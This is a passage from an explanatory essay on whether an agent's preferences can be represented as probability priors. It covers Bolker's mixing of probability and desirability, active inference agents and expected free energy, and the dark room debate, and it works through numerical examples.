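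One could answer that a preference prior only compares single outcomes, never disjunctions. The preferences then depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. With a reward of 2 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one, the preference prior gave lateness 0.12. If the modeller splits lateness into "late in the rain" and "late in the dry", each with a reward of 0, the same calculation gives lateness 0.21 in total, even though the commuter's attitude to late buses hasn't changed.

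Scoring a prospect by the average logarithm of the preference prior over its possible outcomes recovers averaging. But the weights in that average are the outcomes' probabilities, which come from the agent's beliefs, so this approach again needs two distributions.

### Mixing probability and desirability

Jeffrey's theory needs two functions, but it doesn't fully determine which part of an agent's preferences belongs to each. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved this in the 1960s, and Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* has a chapter on it.

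Bolker's starting point is a ranking of propositions that satisfies axioms such as averaging. Broome explains that any such ranking can be represented by dividing one measure by another. The denominator is probability, the numerator is probability times desirability, and the quotient is desirability. Both measures add over incompatible propositions, which is why their quotient averages. One can then mix the two measures to get a new probability and a new desirability:

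P′(A) = P(A) (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The constants a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that the ranking stays in the same order. Second, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the tautology, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Third, cV(A) + d must be positive for every A, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Bolker showed that constants meeting these conditions produce all the alternatives if every proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

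An agent might assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two worlds, a good one with desirability 1 and a bad one with desirability −1. Setting a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5 makes this agent an optimist, and changing c to −0.5 makes it a pessimist.

| | Original | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good world | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the bad world | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
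| Desirability of the good world | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Desirability of the bad world | −1 | −2 | −2/3 |

The optimist thinks the bad world less likely but dreads it more, and the two changes cancel out. A plan whose desirability is 0.5 for the original agent is worth 0.4 to the optimist and 2/3 to the pessimist, and all three prefer it to a plan with a desirability of 0. They still agree after conditioning on the same evidence. No set of preferences between propositions can distinguish the three agents.

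Abram Demski's 2018 post *Probability is real and value is complex* draws each event as an arrow, with probability on the horizontal axis and probability times desirability on the vertical. The arrow's slope is the event's desirability, and mixing the two measures amounts to a linear transformation, such as a rotation. In his example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. The left path is worth 1 in Left World and −0.5 in Right World, while the right path is worth −1 in Left World and 0.5 in Right World, so going left is better on average.

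After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller's beliefs look bizarre. Going left now makes Right World about 75% likely, although the choice of path was originally independent of which world it was. The payoffs have changed to compensate, so the traveller still goes left. Demski takes this to suggest that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation. Several commenters were sceptical, and one preferred to derive probabilities from conditions on coherent belief before introducing preferences.

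The sceptics have a point, because a little more information removes the ambiguity. If situations like this one turn out well half the time, the original agent is calibrated and the other two aren't. One could also ask the agents which world they think is more likely. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* notes that adding such comparative judgements makes the probabilities unique. Rival theories get the same result from preferences over arbitrary gambles, such as a prize that depends on which world is actual. Broome points out that some of the gambles these theories require are causally impossible, since a coin toss can't decide tomorrow's weather.

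Even without extra information, the mixing has limits. Outcomes with the same desirability keep their relative probabilities, because the transformation multiplies those probabilities by the same factor. For the agent in the table, c must lie strictly between −1 and 1, or one of the worlds would get a probability of zero or less. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities can't change.

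The mixing also can't put all of an agent's preferences into the probabilities. The new desirability would then have to be the same for every proposition, which happens only if ad − bc = 0, and the first condition forbids this. The optimist's probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 could equally belong to someone who doesn't care which world is actual. Recovering the preference requires a second function to compare them with, such as the original probabilities. Dividing the optimist's probabilities by the original ones gives 1.5 for the good world and 0.5 for the bad one, which are the values of 1 + 0.5V. Comparing two language models can recover a reward in a similar way.

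## Active inference replaces goals with expectations, from 2009

The first active inference agents had a single set of expectations and no separate goal. This worked on a simple control task, but only with learning switched off during the test. Once agents had to plan, Friston and his colleagues added a second distribution for the agent's preferences, and the two have stayed separate in the standard models ever since.

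### A car that expects to reach the hilltop

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) addresses the mountain-car problem, a common test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A conventional algorithm would reward the car for arriving, then compute a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each combination of position and velocity. Friston and colleagues instead taught the agent controlling the car to expect that it would arrive.

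They first built an artificial version of the landscape, in which extra forces carry the car to the hilltop. They tuned these forces so that the car's long-run distribution of positions and velocities came as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a desired distribution centred on the parking place. Over 16 trials in this landscape, the agent learned how the car moves but could not act. They then removed the extra forces and let the agent act.

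The agent still expected the car to end up on the hill, so its sensations didn't match its predictions. In this model, the only function of action is to reduce such mismatches. The agent backed the car up the far slope, drove it to the goal and kept applying a small force to hold it there.

The agent's learned expectations about the car's motion were false in the new landscape, but they worked as a goal because the agent acted to make them true. Two design choices prevented the agent from correcting the expectations instead. Learning was switched off during the test, and the expectations were given high precision. With slightly lower precision, the car rocked back and forth more cautiously before climbing. As precision fell further, it dithered at the bottom of the valley and eventually stopped resisting gravity.

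Using an expectation as a goal also affected what the agent perceived. In one run, an outside force, like a strong wind, pushed on the agent. The agent hadn't expected this force, so its actions cancelled it, and the agent still reached the hilltop. But according to the paper, the agent didn't perceive the force.

### What "no cost function" meant

The abstract of the 2009 paper says that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". This is true during the test, when the agent receives no reward and computes no value function. But the agent got its preferences from training, in a landscape designed using a desired distribution. The paper acknowledges that the agent's expectations then encode an implicit cost function.

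*Active inference and agency* (2012), by Friston, Samothrakis and Montague, is subtitled "optimal control without cost functions". According to its abstract, the method absorbs reward or cost functions into prior beliefs about how states change and where they end up. So the method still needs the information a cost function would contain, but stores it as a prior.

One motive for the change was to avoid a circular explanation. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* argues that psychologists define reward as whatever reinforces behaviour, so explaining behaviour by reward is circular. Priors are supposed to avoid this problem because evolution can explain them. An animal expects to be in the states typical of its kind, and animals without such expectations tend not to survive. However, evolution could just as well explain why water is rewarding to a thirsty animal. And a researcher who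 infers an animal's priors from its behaviour, then uses them to explain that behaviour, is also reasoning in a circle.

Proponents also cite the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible piece of evidence, and it is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that, given a loss function and certain technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior or is a limit of rules that do. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, use the theorem to argue that any admissible behaviour is optimal for some pair of a prior and a cost function. They add that the pair isn't unique, which suggests that a change in the cost function can be offset by a change in the prior.

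For example, suppose a commuter thinks the bus will be late with probability 0.25. They assign a loss of 8 to waiting for a late bus and a loss of 2 to taking a taxi when the bus is on time. The expected loss is 0.25 × 8 = 2 for waiting and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for the taxi, so they take the taxi. A second commuter assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake but thinks the bus will be late with probability 4/7. Their expected losses are 4/7 for waiting and 3/7 for the taxi, which are in the same ratio, so they also take the taxi. New evidence multiplies both commuters' odds of lateness by the same factor, so their choices will continue to match.

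Wald's theorem starts from a loss function and pairs it with a prior, so it doesn't show that the loss function can be removed. The second commuter still needs one, because without it neither waiting for a late bus nor paying for a needless taxi would be a mistake.

It also doesn't show that the prior would be accurate as a belief. If a quarter of buses are late, the second commuter overestimates lateness by 32 percentage points. A record of arrival times would expose this error, which can't be inferred from the two commuters' choices between bus and taxi. Such a record could also distinguish the optimist from the pessimist in Bolker's construction.

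### Expected free energy

The mountain-car agent compares its expectations with sensations as they arrive. An agent that plans has to compare actions before taking them, so it must predict their outcomes. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) gave a planning agent a prior belief that its actions minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain. Later models usually minimise expected free energy, which adds a reward for information.

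Let Q(s | a) be the agent's prediction of hidden states if it takes action a, such as whether there is food in the fridge, and Q(o | a) its prediction of what it will observe. Let P̃(o) be the preference prior. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, starts from this definition:

G(a) = E[log Q(s | a) − log P̃(o, s)]

The average E runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts for action a. The joint distribution P̃(o, s) splits into P̃(o) and a distribution over states given the observation. For the second part, the usual approximation uses Q(s | o, a), the agent's own belief about the state after the observation. This gives

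G(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[log Q(s | o, a) − log Q(s | a)]

The first term is the cross-entropy between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. It is low if the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation and its beliefs before it. Since the agent seeks a low G, it favours actions that should bring preferred observations and information about the state.

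The information gain can be rewritten as the entropy (the average surprise) of the predicted observations, minus the average entropy of the observation once the state is known. Substituting this gives

G(a) = D(Q(o | a) ‖ P̃(o)) + E[H(o | s)]

Researchers call these two terms risk and ambiguity. If observations fully reveal the state, ambiguity is zero and G is just the KL divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes.

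For example, suppose the preference prior gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. One action yields food with probability 0.6 and another with 0.3, and the agent can always see whether it has food. With natural logarithms, the first action scores

0.6 log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

and the second scores about 1.03, so the first is better. The standard models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating −G and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If these were the only two actions, the agent's prior would favour the first with a probability of about 67%.

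### Matching a distribution

Adding two more actions to the example reveals something odd.

| Probability of food | Cross-entropy with the preference prior | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

An action that always yields food scores 0.105, which is worse than the score for an action that yields it nine times out of ten. Certain food ranks first in the cross-entropy column, as it would in ordinary decision theory if the reward were log P̃(o). Information gain reverses the order because the agent learns something from an uncertain outcome, even if only whether it got food this time. The agent therefore tries to match the preference prior, so if the prior gives food a probability of 0.9, the agent aims to get no food one time in ten.

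A designer can make the problem negligible by sharpening the prior. If the prior probability of food is 0.999, then being certain of getting food scores only 0.001. But the designer then has to choose that probability for the behaviour it produces, so it is no longer an estimate of anything.

### Two distributions in the working models

Every score in the table comes from comparing two distributions. If 0.9 were also the agent's forecast, it would expect food with probability 0.9 whatever it did. Every action would score zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. The mountain-car agent needed only one set of expectations because it could compare them with input from the world. When planning, an agent has to compare them with its model's predictions instead.

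Some papers describe the arrangement differently. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) write that an agent's goals are part of its generative model, the probability model that links hidden states to observations. But their implementation treats reward as a separate channel of observation. A neural network learns to predict the reward from the state, and the program scores a plan by how probable the predicted rewards are under a prior preference. So the agent has one distribution for the rewards it predicts and another for those it prefers.

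Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, write that when an agent uses expected free energy, its prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of the generative model. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* separates beliefs from preferences in two steps. The agent first works out its beliefs about the consequences of its actions, and a motivation function then assigns values to the actions. Expected free energy is one such function, and others can replace it without changing the beliefs. This would be impossible if the beliefs already contained the preferences.

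The two distributions also respond differently to experience. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) built agents whose predictive model changes with evidence, while their preference distribution stays as the designer set it. They note that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should want. Such agents therefore fit the weak form of the claim that preferences are priors.

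### Desirable and achievable outcomes

Separate distributions have to be combined before the agent can act, and Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, argue that Bayesian inference doesn't determine how. If an agent wanted one particular outcome, it could condition on that outcome and infer which action would most probably have led to it. With a whole distribution of desired outcomes, it could use Jeffrey conditioning, the rule from Lewis's 1988 proof, putting the desired probabilities where the evidence would normally go:

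P(a | desired) = Σ P(a | o) P̃(o)

This is like drawing a goal at random from the preference prior and then inferring how to reach it. Gottwald and Braun object that the draw depends only on how desirable each goal is, not on whether the agent can achieve it.

Suppose an agent's preference prior assigns probability 0.7 to a feast, 0.25 to a sandwich and 0.05 to no food. The agent can wait outside a banquet, where it has a 1% chance of getting in and otherwise eats nothing, or go to the kitchen, where it is certain to get a sandwich. Only waiting can lead to a feast or to no food, so Jeffrey's rule gives waiting their combined probability of 0.75, even though waiting nearly always leaves the agent without food.

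Expected free energy avoids this mistake because it accounts for the predicted chance of a feast. Waiting scores 2.91 and going to the kitchen scores 1.39, so the agent would go to the kitchen with about 82% probability. But active inference researchers have combined the two distributions in more than one way. The most popular method raises the prior probability of actions with low expected free energy. Another multiplies the predicted outcome probabilities by the preference prior, which is a version of an older method that treats rewards as evidence of success. Gottwald and Braun report that the proposals behave very differently even in simple simulations.

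Gottwald and Braun also find that perception and action don't minimise a single quantity in the popular method, although one of the theory's attractions is that they are supposed to. In ordinary variational inference, an algorithm adjusts an approximate distribution until it fits a fixed target. Here the target contains G, which depends on the approximate distribution, so the target changes as the algorithm adjusts the distribution. Implementations generally don't account for this, and perception and action minimise two different free energies. Gottwald and Braun think proponents must either call the method an approximation or give up the idea of a single free energy.

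The ambiguity term causes a further problem, since it can give very different scores to two actions with the same chance of success. Suppose a fridge has food in it with probability 0.6, and a vending machine delivers food at random 60% of the time. Opening the fridge reveals its state, so the ambiguity is zero and G is 0.31. The agent has nothing left to learn about the machine, so using it has a G of 0.98. The agent would even rather open a fridge that has food only one time in three, which scores 0.93, than use the machine.

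Curiosity of this kind is useful if the agent can act on what it learns. Wei proves a bound on how much reward an agent loses by minimising expected free energy instead of following the best possible policy, and shows that the information term can make up for planning that ignores future observations. But the agent gets credit even for information it has no use for, so Wei warns that it may be distracted from collecting rewards.

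Proponents of active inference do not seem to have published a direct reply to Gottwald and Braun, but later papers address some of the same problems.

### Soft and hard preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how the shape of the preference distribution affects behaviour. Their agents had five time steps to get from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner, and had to learn how their actions moved them. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, whereas soft preferences spread it according to distance from the goal. Some agents had a different preference distribution for each time step, marking out a route, while others had only the final goal. They trained ten agents for each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes.

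Agents with hard preferences and a marked route did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about the rest of the grid. Without a marked route, both kinds of agent improved at first, then failed much more often around episode 50 before recovering.

The reason is that KL divergence can be lower for an uncertain prediction than for a certain one. Suppose the goal tile has a preference of 0.92 and the other eight have 0.01 each. An agent that is certain it will be on a wrong tile gets a risk score of 4.6 for that step, whereas one that considers all nine tiles equally likely gets 1.9. A familiar route to the goal takes four moves and crosses three wrong tiles, so its total risk is about 13.9. An untried route totals only 7.6 if its outcome is completely unknown at every step. The agent may therefore rate a route that fails above one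 it knows will work.

These numbers are only an illustration, but Torresan and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They note that the pattern can also encourage exploration, since an agent that tries an unfamiliar route learns where it leads. Soft preferences reduced the problem, as did hard preferences combined with a marked route.

They conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Soft preferences correspond to frequent rewards, hard preferences to rare ones, and a marked route to the intermediate rewards that engineers add to make a task easier to learn. If so, the agent is free of rewards more in its notation than in how it is engineered.

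### Corrections for a combined distribution

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts with the approach closest to a single distribution. It multiplies a model that predicts observations, states and the effects of actions by preference priors. Ordinary variational inference on the product isn't enough for good planning, because it can settle on a future in which things happen to go well, even if no policy available to the agent could bring it about.

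The method therefore needs two kinds of correction. One, which earlier researchers had proposed, penalises the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. With this correction alone, the agent maximises expected reward and chooses certain food, as in the cross-entropy column of the food table. If the objective also subtracts the entropy of the predicted next state, given the current state and the action, it becomes the KL score, under which a 0.9 chance of food is best. Further terms for observations penalise ambiguity and reward the agent for learning about its model's parameters. Planning by expected free energy requires all of these terms.

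The paper also addresses a problem in earlier work by some of the same authors, which had expressed the reward for information as extra priors that depended on the distribution the agent was trying to compute. Nuijten and colleagues show that these priors are equivalent to explicit entropy terms, and derive an algorithm that optimises everything together. In three grid worlds, agents using the full objective outperformed agents that lacked either kind of correction.

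This gives active inference a single objective for planning, but it doesn't fully answer Gottwald and Braun's complaint that how to combine beliefs and preferences is a design choice. Nuijten and colleagues themselves treat the entropy terms as a modelling choice, separate from the generative model. The corrections are necessary because multiplying predictions by preferences doesn't distinguish futures that are probable because the agent can bring them about from those that are probable only because the agent would like them.

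## The dark room problem and beliefs that may not update, from 2012

If an agent only tries to avoid surprise, it seems it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there will contradict its predictions. People and most other animals don't do this. Critics call this mismatch the dark room problem, and many conclude that behaviour must have some aim besides reducing surprise.

The objection applies to active inference and to two broader ideas. Friston's free energy principle holds that all living things act to keep their surprise low. Predictive processing is a family of theories that say the brain's main or only task is to reduce its prediction errors. Defenders of these ideas usually reply that people expect light, food and company, so a dark room would surprise them. But anyone who stayed in the room for long would have plenty of evidence against those expectations.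 Beliefs should change in response to such evidence, so expectations that don't change look more like desires.

### The 2012 exchange

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton points out that surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Someone who goes to a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch may be surprised until they realise it is an athletics meeting. If agents can have any model, the theory can explain why they avoid dark rooms, but seems true by definition. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensations, the theory predicts that agents will move into the nearest dark room.

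Friston distinguishes two quantities. H(s) is the average surprise of sensations on their own, and a dark room keeps it low. H(s | m) is the average surprise for an agent with model m, which makes it a kind of cross-entropy. A dark room offers little to sense, but it surprises an agent whose model predicts a varied world. The model includes the agent's body and whatever evolution has built into it, so it differs between species. Animals that evolved to live in caves would find a dark room normal.

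Thornton replies by imagining four camera robots at a football ground, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities in different ways. A pink blob appears in the corner of their images. One robot tries to see the blob's edge more sharply and crashes into a barrier. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A third treats plain colour as improbable and wanders until it comes across a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant and flees. So we can predict very little from the instruction to minimise surprise until someone specifies the model.

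Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution would select it. Clark doubts this because many species live in the same woodland, and it is unclear what would make one of them optimal.

Friston admits that part of his position is a tautology, since "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". He compares it to the statement that the fittest organisms survive. The comparison seems fair, but it leaves a lot to explain. A researcher who says an animal avoids the dark because of what it expects needs evidence of that expectation besides the avoidance itself.

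### Whether the room still attracts

The answer depends on what the agent minimises. Suppose the dark room always gives the same observation, darkness without food. Outside it is light, and the agent finds food with probability 0.6. An agent with human-like preferences might assign a preference prior of 0.85 to light with food, 0.10 to light without food and 0.05 to darkness without food. A cave animal might assign 0.90 to darkness without food and 0.05 to each of the other two. Suppose also that going outside would reveal whether there is food nearby, an expected information gain of 0.97 bits.

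| What the agent minimises | Dark room | Outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surprise | 0 | 0.97 | Room |
| Surprise relative to human-like preferences | 4.32 | 1.47 | Outside |
| Expected free energy, human-like preferences | 4.32 | 0.50 | Outside |
| Expected free energy, equal preferences | 1.58 | 0.61 | Outside |
| Expected free energy, cave animal | 0.15 | 3.35 | Room |

All scores are in bits, and lower is better. Plain surprise is the entropy of the observations, which is zero in the dark room, so the original objection holds for an agent that minimises plain surprise. The room scores far worse than the alternative when surprise is measured against human-like preferences.

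Expected free energy also rewards expected information gain, so an agent that minimizes it will go outside even if it likes all three observations equally. The expected gain shrinks as the agent learns, and once it knows whether there is food outside, it has no reason to prefer going out or staying in. The cave animal stays in even though it could learn something outside, because its preference for darkness outweighs the expected information gain.

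Information gain can explain why an agent explores, but the preferences have to explain why it doesn't eventually come back and stay in the dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) treats these as separate questions and calls the dark room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent without preferences has a model that fits its environment when it reaches the minimum of free energy, while an agent with preferences also gets what it prefers.

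Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, argues that the dark room problem is a cluster of three problems. The negative problem is why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't avoid all stimulation. Measuring surprise against the agent's model solves this. The positive problem is whether such an agent would play, explore and take unexpected opportunities, as living things do. The triviality problem is whether the theory is still testable if it can credit an animal with any prior that evolution might have given it. Sims thinks each answer tends to lead to the next problem. A model that predicts food and light keeps the agent out of the dark room, but it also replaces desires with predictions. Explaining where those predictions came from then tends to require the broadest and least testable version of the theory.

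### The 2020 revival

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the theory can't use hunger to explain why someone would leave the dark room, because "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote this argument and add that a prediction error can always be removed in two ways. A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can find water or stop predicting that they are drinking. The second option is often easier, so the theory has to explain why anyone gets up to find water.

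One solution to the dark room problem is that some predictions, such as that we will drink when thirsty, can't be revised. But people who are fasting, on a hunger strike or afraid that the water is unsafe don't drink when they are thirsty. A prediction that listed all such exceptions would be hard to explain as innate, since nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. Sun and Firestone argue that with enough exceptions, the prediction would describe what people do without explaining it.

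Sun and Firestone also compare the theory to behaviourism. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that an explanation this flexible explains nothing. Sun and Firestone worry that "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same defect.

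Two replies appeared in the same journal. Seth, Millidge and colleagues base theirs, *Curious Inferences*, on information gain. They argue that to keep surprise low over a long period, an agent must first learn about the world, so it leaves the room and accepts more surprise in the short term. They say this yields testable predictions about behaviour such as eye movements. They concede that it may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing hypotheses rather than a hypothesis itself.

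Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond that "the long term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also point out that people replay songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip. Neither activity is likely to improve later predictions. These examples are convincing evidence that curiosity doesn't explain everything people do outside the room, but it could still explain some of it.

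The other reply, by Van de Cruys and colleagues, relies on what they call optimistic predictions. On their account, the body expects adequate glucose even during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. They accept that optimism affects what an agent believes, and they describe its posterior beliefs as the best mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence. They also cite older work suggesting that depressed people are both more realistic and less motivated, which they interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and useful optimism.

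Sun and Firestone first answer by imagining the room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. This room would satisfy every prediction about glucose and temperature, yet most people would still want to leave. A defender can add predictions about friends and hikes. But Sun and Firestone think calling these predictions "optimistic" brings desires back into the theory, because an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that one will get what one wants. For example, an optimistic ascetic predicts a day alone in meditation, which a sociable person might find gloomy.

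Their other argument concerns pessimistic predictions. Suppose you predict that you will drink too much on a night out, so you bring less cash and ask your friends to keep an eye on you. If predictions cause actions that fulfil them, your prediction should instead make you drink more.

Suppose you expect to drink too much with probability 0.8, and bringing less cash would lower that to 0.3. If a separate preference prior gives drinking too much a probability of only 0.1, bringing less cash reduces the KL divergence between your predictions and preferences from 1.97 bits to 0.22. But if you have only one distribution, the prediction of 0.8 is also the goal. Bringing the usual amount then matches it exactly, while bringing less creates a divergence of 0.84 bits, so you have no reason to bring less.

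Sun and Firestone consider two replies. One is that people don't know their real predictions, and the other is that the real prediction is "I'll drink too much or I'll take steps to prevent it". They find the first implausible and think the second is hard to constrain. Neither reply seems to account for someone who expects their favoured candidate to lose and campaigns anyway.

### An expectation of food that learns from hunger

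The standard answer to the dark room problem requires an agent to keep expecting food even when it goes hungry. Suppose instead that this expectation updates like an ordinary belief, and that the agent starts with a Beta(9,1) distribution over its probability of being fed on any given day. A Beta distribution represents uncertainty about a probability, and here the two numbers act like counts of nine fed days and one unfed day already seen. The mean is therefore 9/10, or 0.9. Each further fed day adds 1 to the first number and each unfed day adds 1 to the second, so after twenty unfed days in a row the mean falls to 9/30, or 0.30.

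| Unfed days | Expected probability of food | Surprise if fed (bits) | Surprise if unfed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.51 |

At first, the agent can avoid surprise by eating. After eight days without food, it has no reason to prefer food to hunger, and from the ninth day food would surprise it more than hunger. If this expectation is its only goal, the agent stops wanting food and tries to stay hungry. After almost three weeks without food, a 0.30 probability of food is a sensible forecast, perhaps even too high, and it is disastrous only because the agent also uses it as a goal.

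Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw raised a similar problem in 2012, in a passage that Sims quotes. They asked whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unusual for her. Sims suggests a defender could appeal to a deeper prior about being fed or acquiring resources, which would lead her to accept the ticket. But a lifetime of poverty is evidence against that prior too, and would weaken it unless something prevents it from updating.

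A designer could protect the expectation of food by making the prior more confident. A Beta(900,100) prior has the same mean of 0.9, but twenty unfed days lower it only to 0.88, and reaching 0.5 would take 800. The agent now keeps looking for food, but it also thinks it has an 88% chance of eating tomorrow, so it has little reason to ration what it finds. No setting of the prior's confidence gives the hungry agent both a realistic forecast and a strong desire for food. It could have both by keeping a forecast of 0.30 in one distribution and a preference of 0.9 in another.

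Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that precision varies with the situation and the kind of prediction. Expectations about glucose are innate and highly precise, while others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily become more precise than those about the body. The agent's model also includes expectations about when to act on a prediction error and when to update its beliefs.

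This explains why the hunger striker doesn't eat, and it could also explain why they still want to. The body keeps predicting adequate glucose, and the striker feels the resulting errors as hunger, while a higher-level prediction of not eating controls what they do. But the explanation now uses at least two predictions, and the one about glucose has to persist for weeks despite contrary evidence.

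Sims asks why innate priors don't update in response to prediction errors. If the brain represents them in its model, they should update. If they are fixed features of the body, such as its metabolism, they can't, but that leaves unexplained how metabolism takes part in the brain's inferences.

Sims explores the answer that bodily processes and evolution minimise free energy too. Cyanobacteria, for example, have an internal clock that separates photosynthesis by day from nitrogen fixation by night. The clock's built-in rhythm can be treated as a prior. Photosynthesis at an unexpected hour raises phosphate levels, which work like a prediction error and reset the clock. On this view, evolution updates the built-in rhythm over many generations. This may explain where a stubborn prior comes from, but a prior that only evolution can revise still resists evidence throughout an animal's life, so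 for the animal it works as a desire.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) reject the long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. Using a simulated agent, they propose that this belief is the main source of the paradox. If a model only has to produce useful behaviour, a false expectation of food isn't a mistake and needn't change. The mountain-car agent's expectations about the car's motion were also false but useful. But this solution no longer treats the expectation of food as an estimate of how likely food is, so it doesn't show that one number can be both an accurate forecast and a lasting goal.

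### Whether predictive minds need desires

The dark room problem is now mostly an argument about desire. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argues that existing solutions within predictive processing either don't fit the evidence or require infeasible amounts of computation. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid these objections, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

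Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, a letter he archived without publishing in a journal, adds a practical objection. On the standard version of the theory, only prediction errors travel up through the brain's hierarchy. A simple error signal uses little bandwidth, but it shows only that a guess is wrong, so finding the right answer takes many rounds of guessing, and an animal with a lion approaching doesn't have time for them. A signal rich enough to identify an elephant at once could just describe the elephant. This objection applies to perception as well as motivation, and Klein accepts that prediction-error models succeed in some local cases, such as motor control. But it means that redescribing a desire as a prediction isn't enough to show that the brain works that way.

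Clark defends the single-state view in *Beyond desire* (2020). He argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, and that some of these predictions can bring about action. A single construct therefore serves as both belief and desire. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld make the related argument that "first priors", predictions that have priority over others in the hierarchy, can motivate action. Krupnik instead defines desire as an inference that starts from the agent's changing feelings and ends with how much confidence to place in particular plans.

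All three proposals treat some predictions or inferences as special. A prediction that takes priority over the evidence behaves as philosophers have said desires do, so this dispute may be partly about what to call it. But renaming it doesn't answer Yon and colleagues' objection about the hand and the mug, that one state can't represent both where the hand is and where its owner wants it to be. Clark could reply, perhaps correctly, that different predictions represent the two positions. He would then keep the claim that the mind has only one kind of state but give up the claim that a single prediction can be both a belief and a desire.

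The weak form of the claim avoids this problem because it has separate terms for beliefs and preferences. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer defended this form in 2022, and Wilson and colleagues apply it to AI agents in their 2026 paper. Wilson and colleagues also say that if an agent does something strange, an observer can inspect its model to see whether a mistaken belief or an unusual preference was responsible. With only one distribution, the observer couldn't tell whether an agent that gives food a probability of 0.9 during a famine is badly informed or hungry.

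Separate terms for beliefs and preferences don't guarantee accurate beliefs. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) model an agent that values some beliefs for reasons other than their truth, such as comfort or acceptance by a group. When evidence arrives, the agent weighs the utility of holding a belief against a penalty for changing its mind, measured by the KL divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones. In simulations, simple versions of the model reproduce confirmation bias and the tendency of opposed groups to move further apart. Hyland and Albarracin regard such biases as adaptive, given the drawbacks a person can face in changing their mind. But the agent's beliefs depend on utility as well as on its prior and the evidence, even though the model's equations have a separate term for utility.

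## Conditioning on success makes a model optimistic about the world, 2018 to 2022

In Hyland and Albarracin's model, utility affects beliefs by design. It can also affect them by accident when a program plans by inference, which means assuming a good outcome and working out which actions would probably have led to it. Because a good outcome is evidence of good luck as well as good choices, a program that conditions on success will tend to overestimate its luck, which can lead it to choose badly.

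### Treating success as evidence

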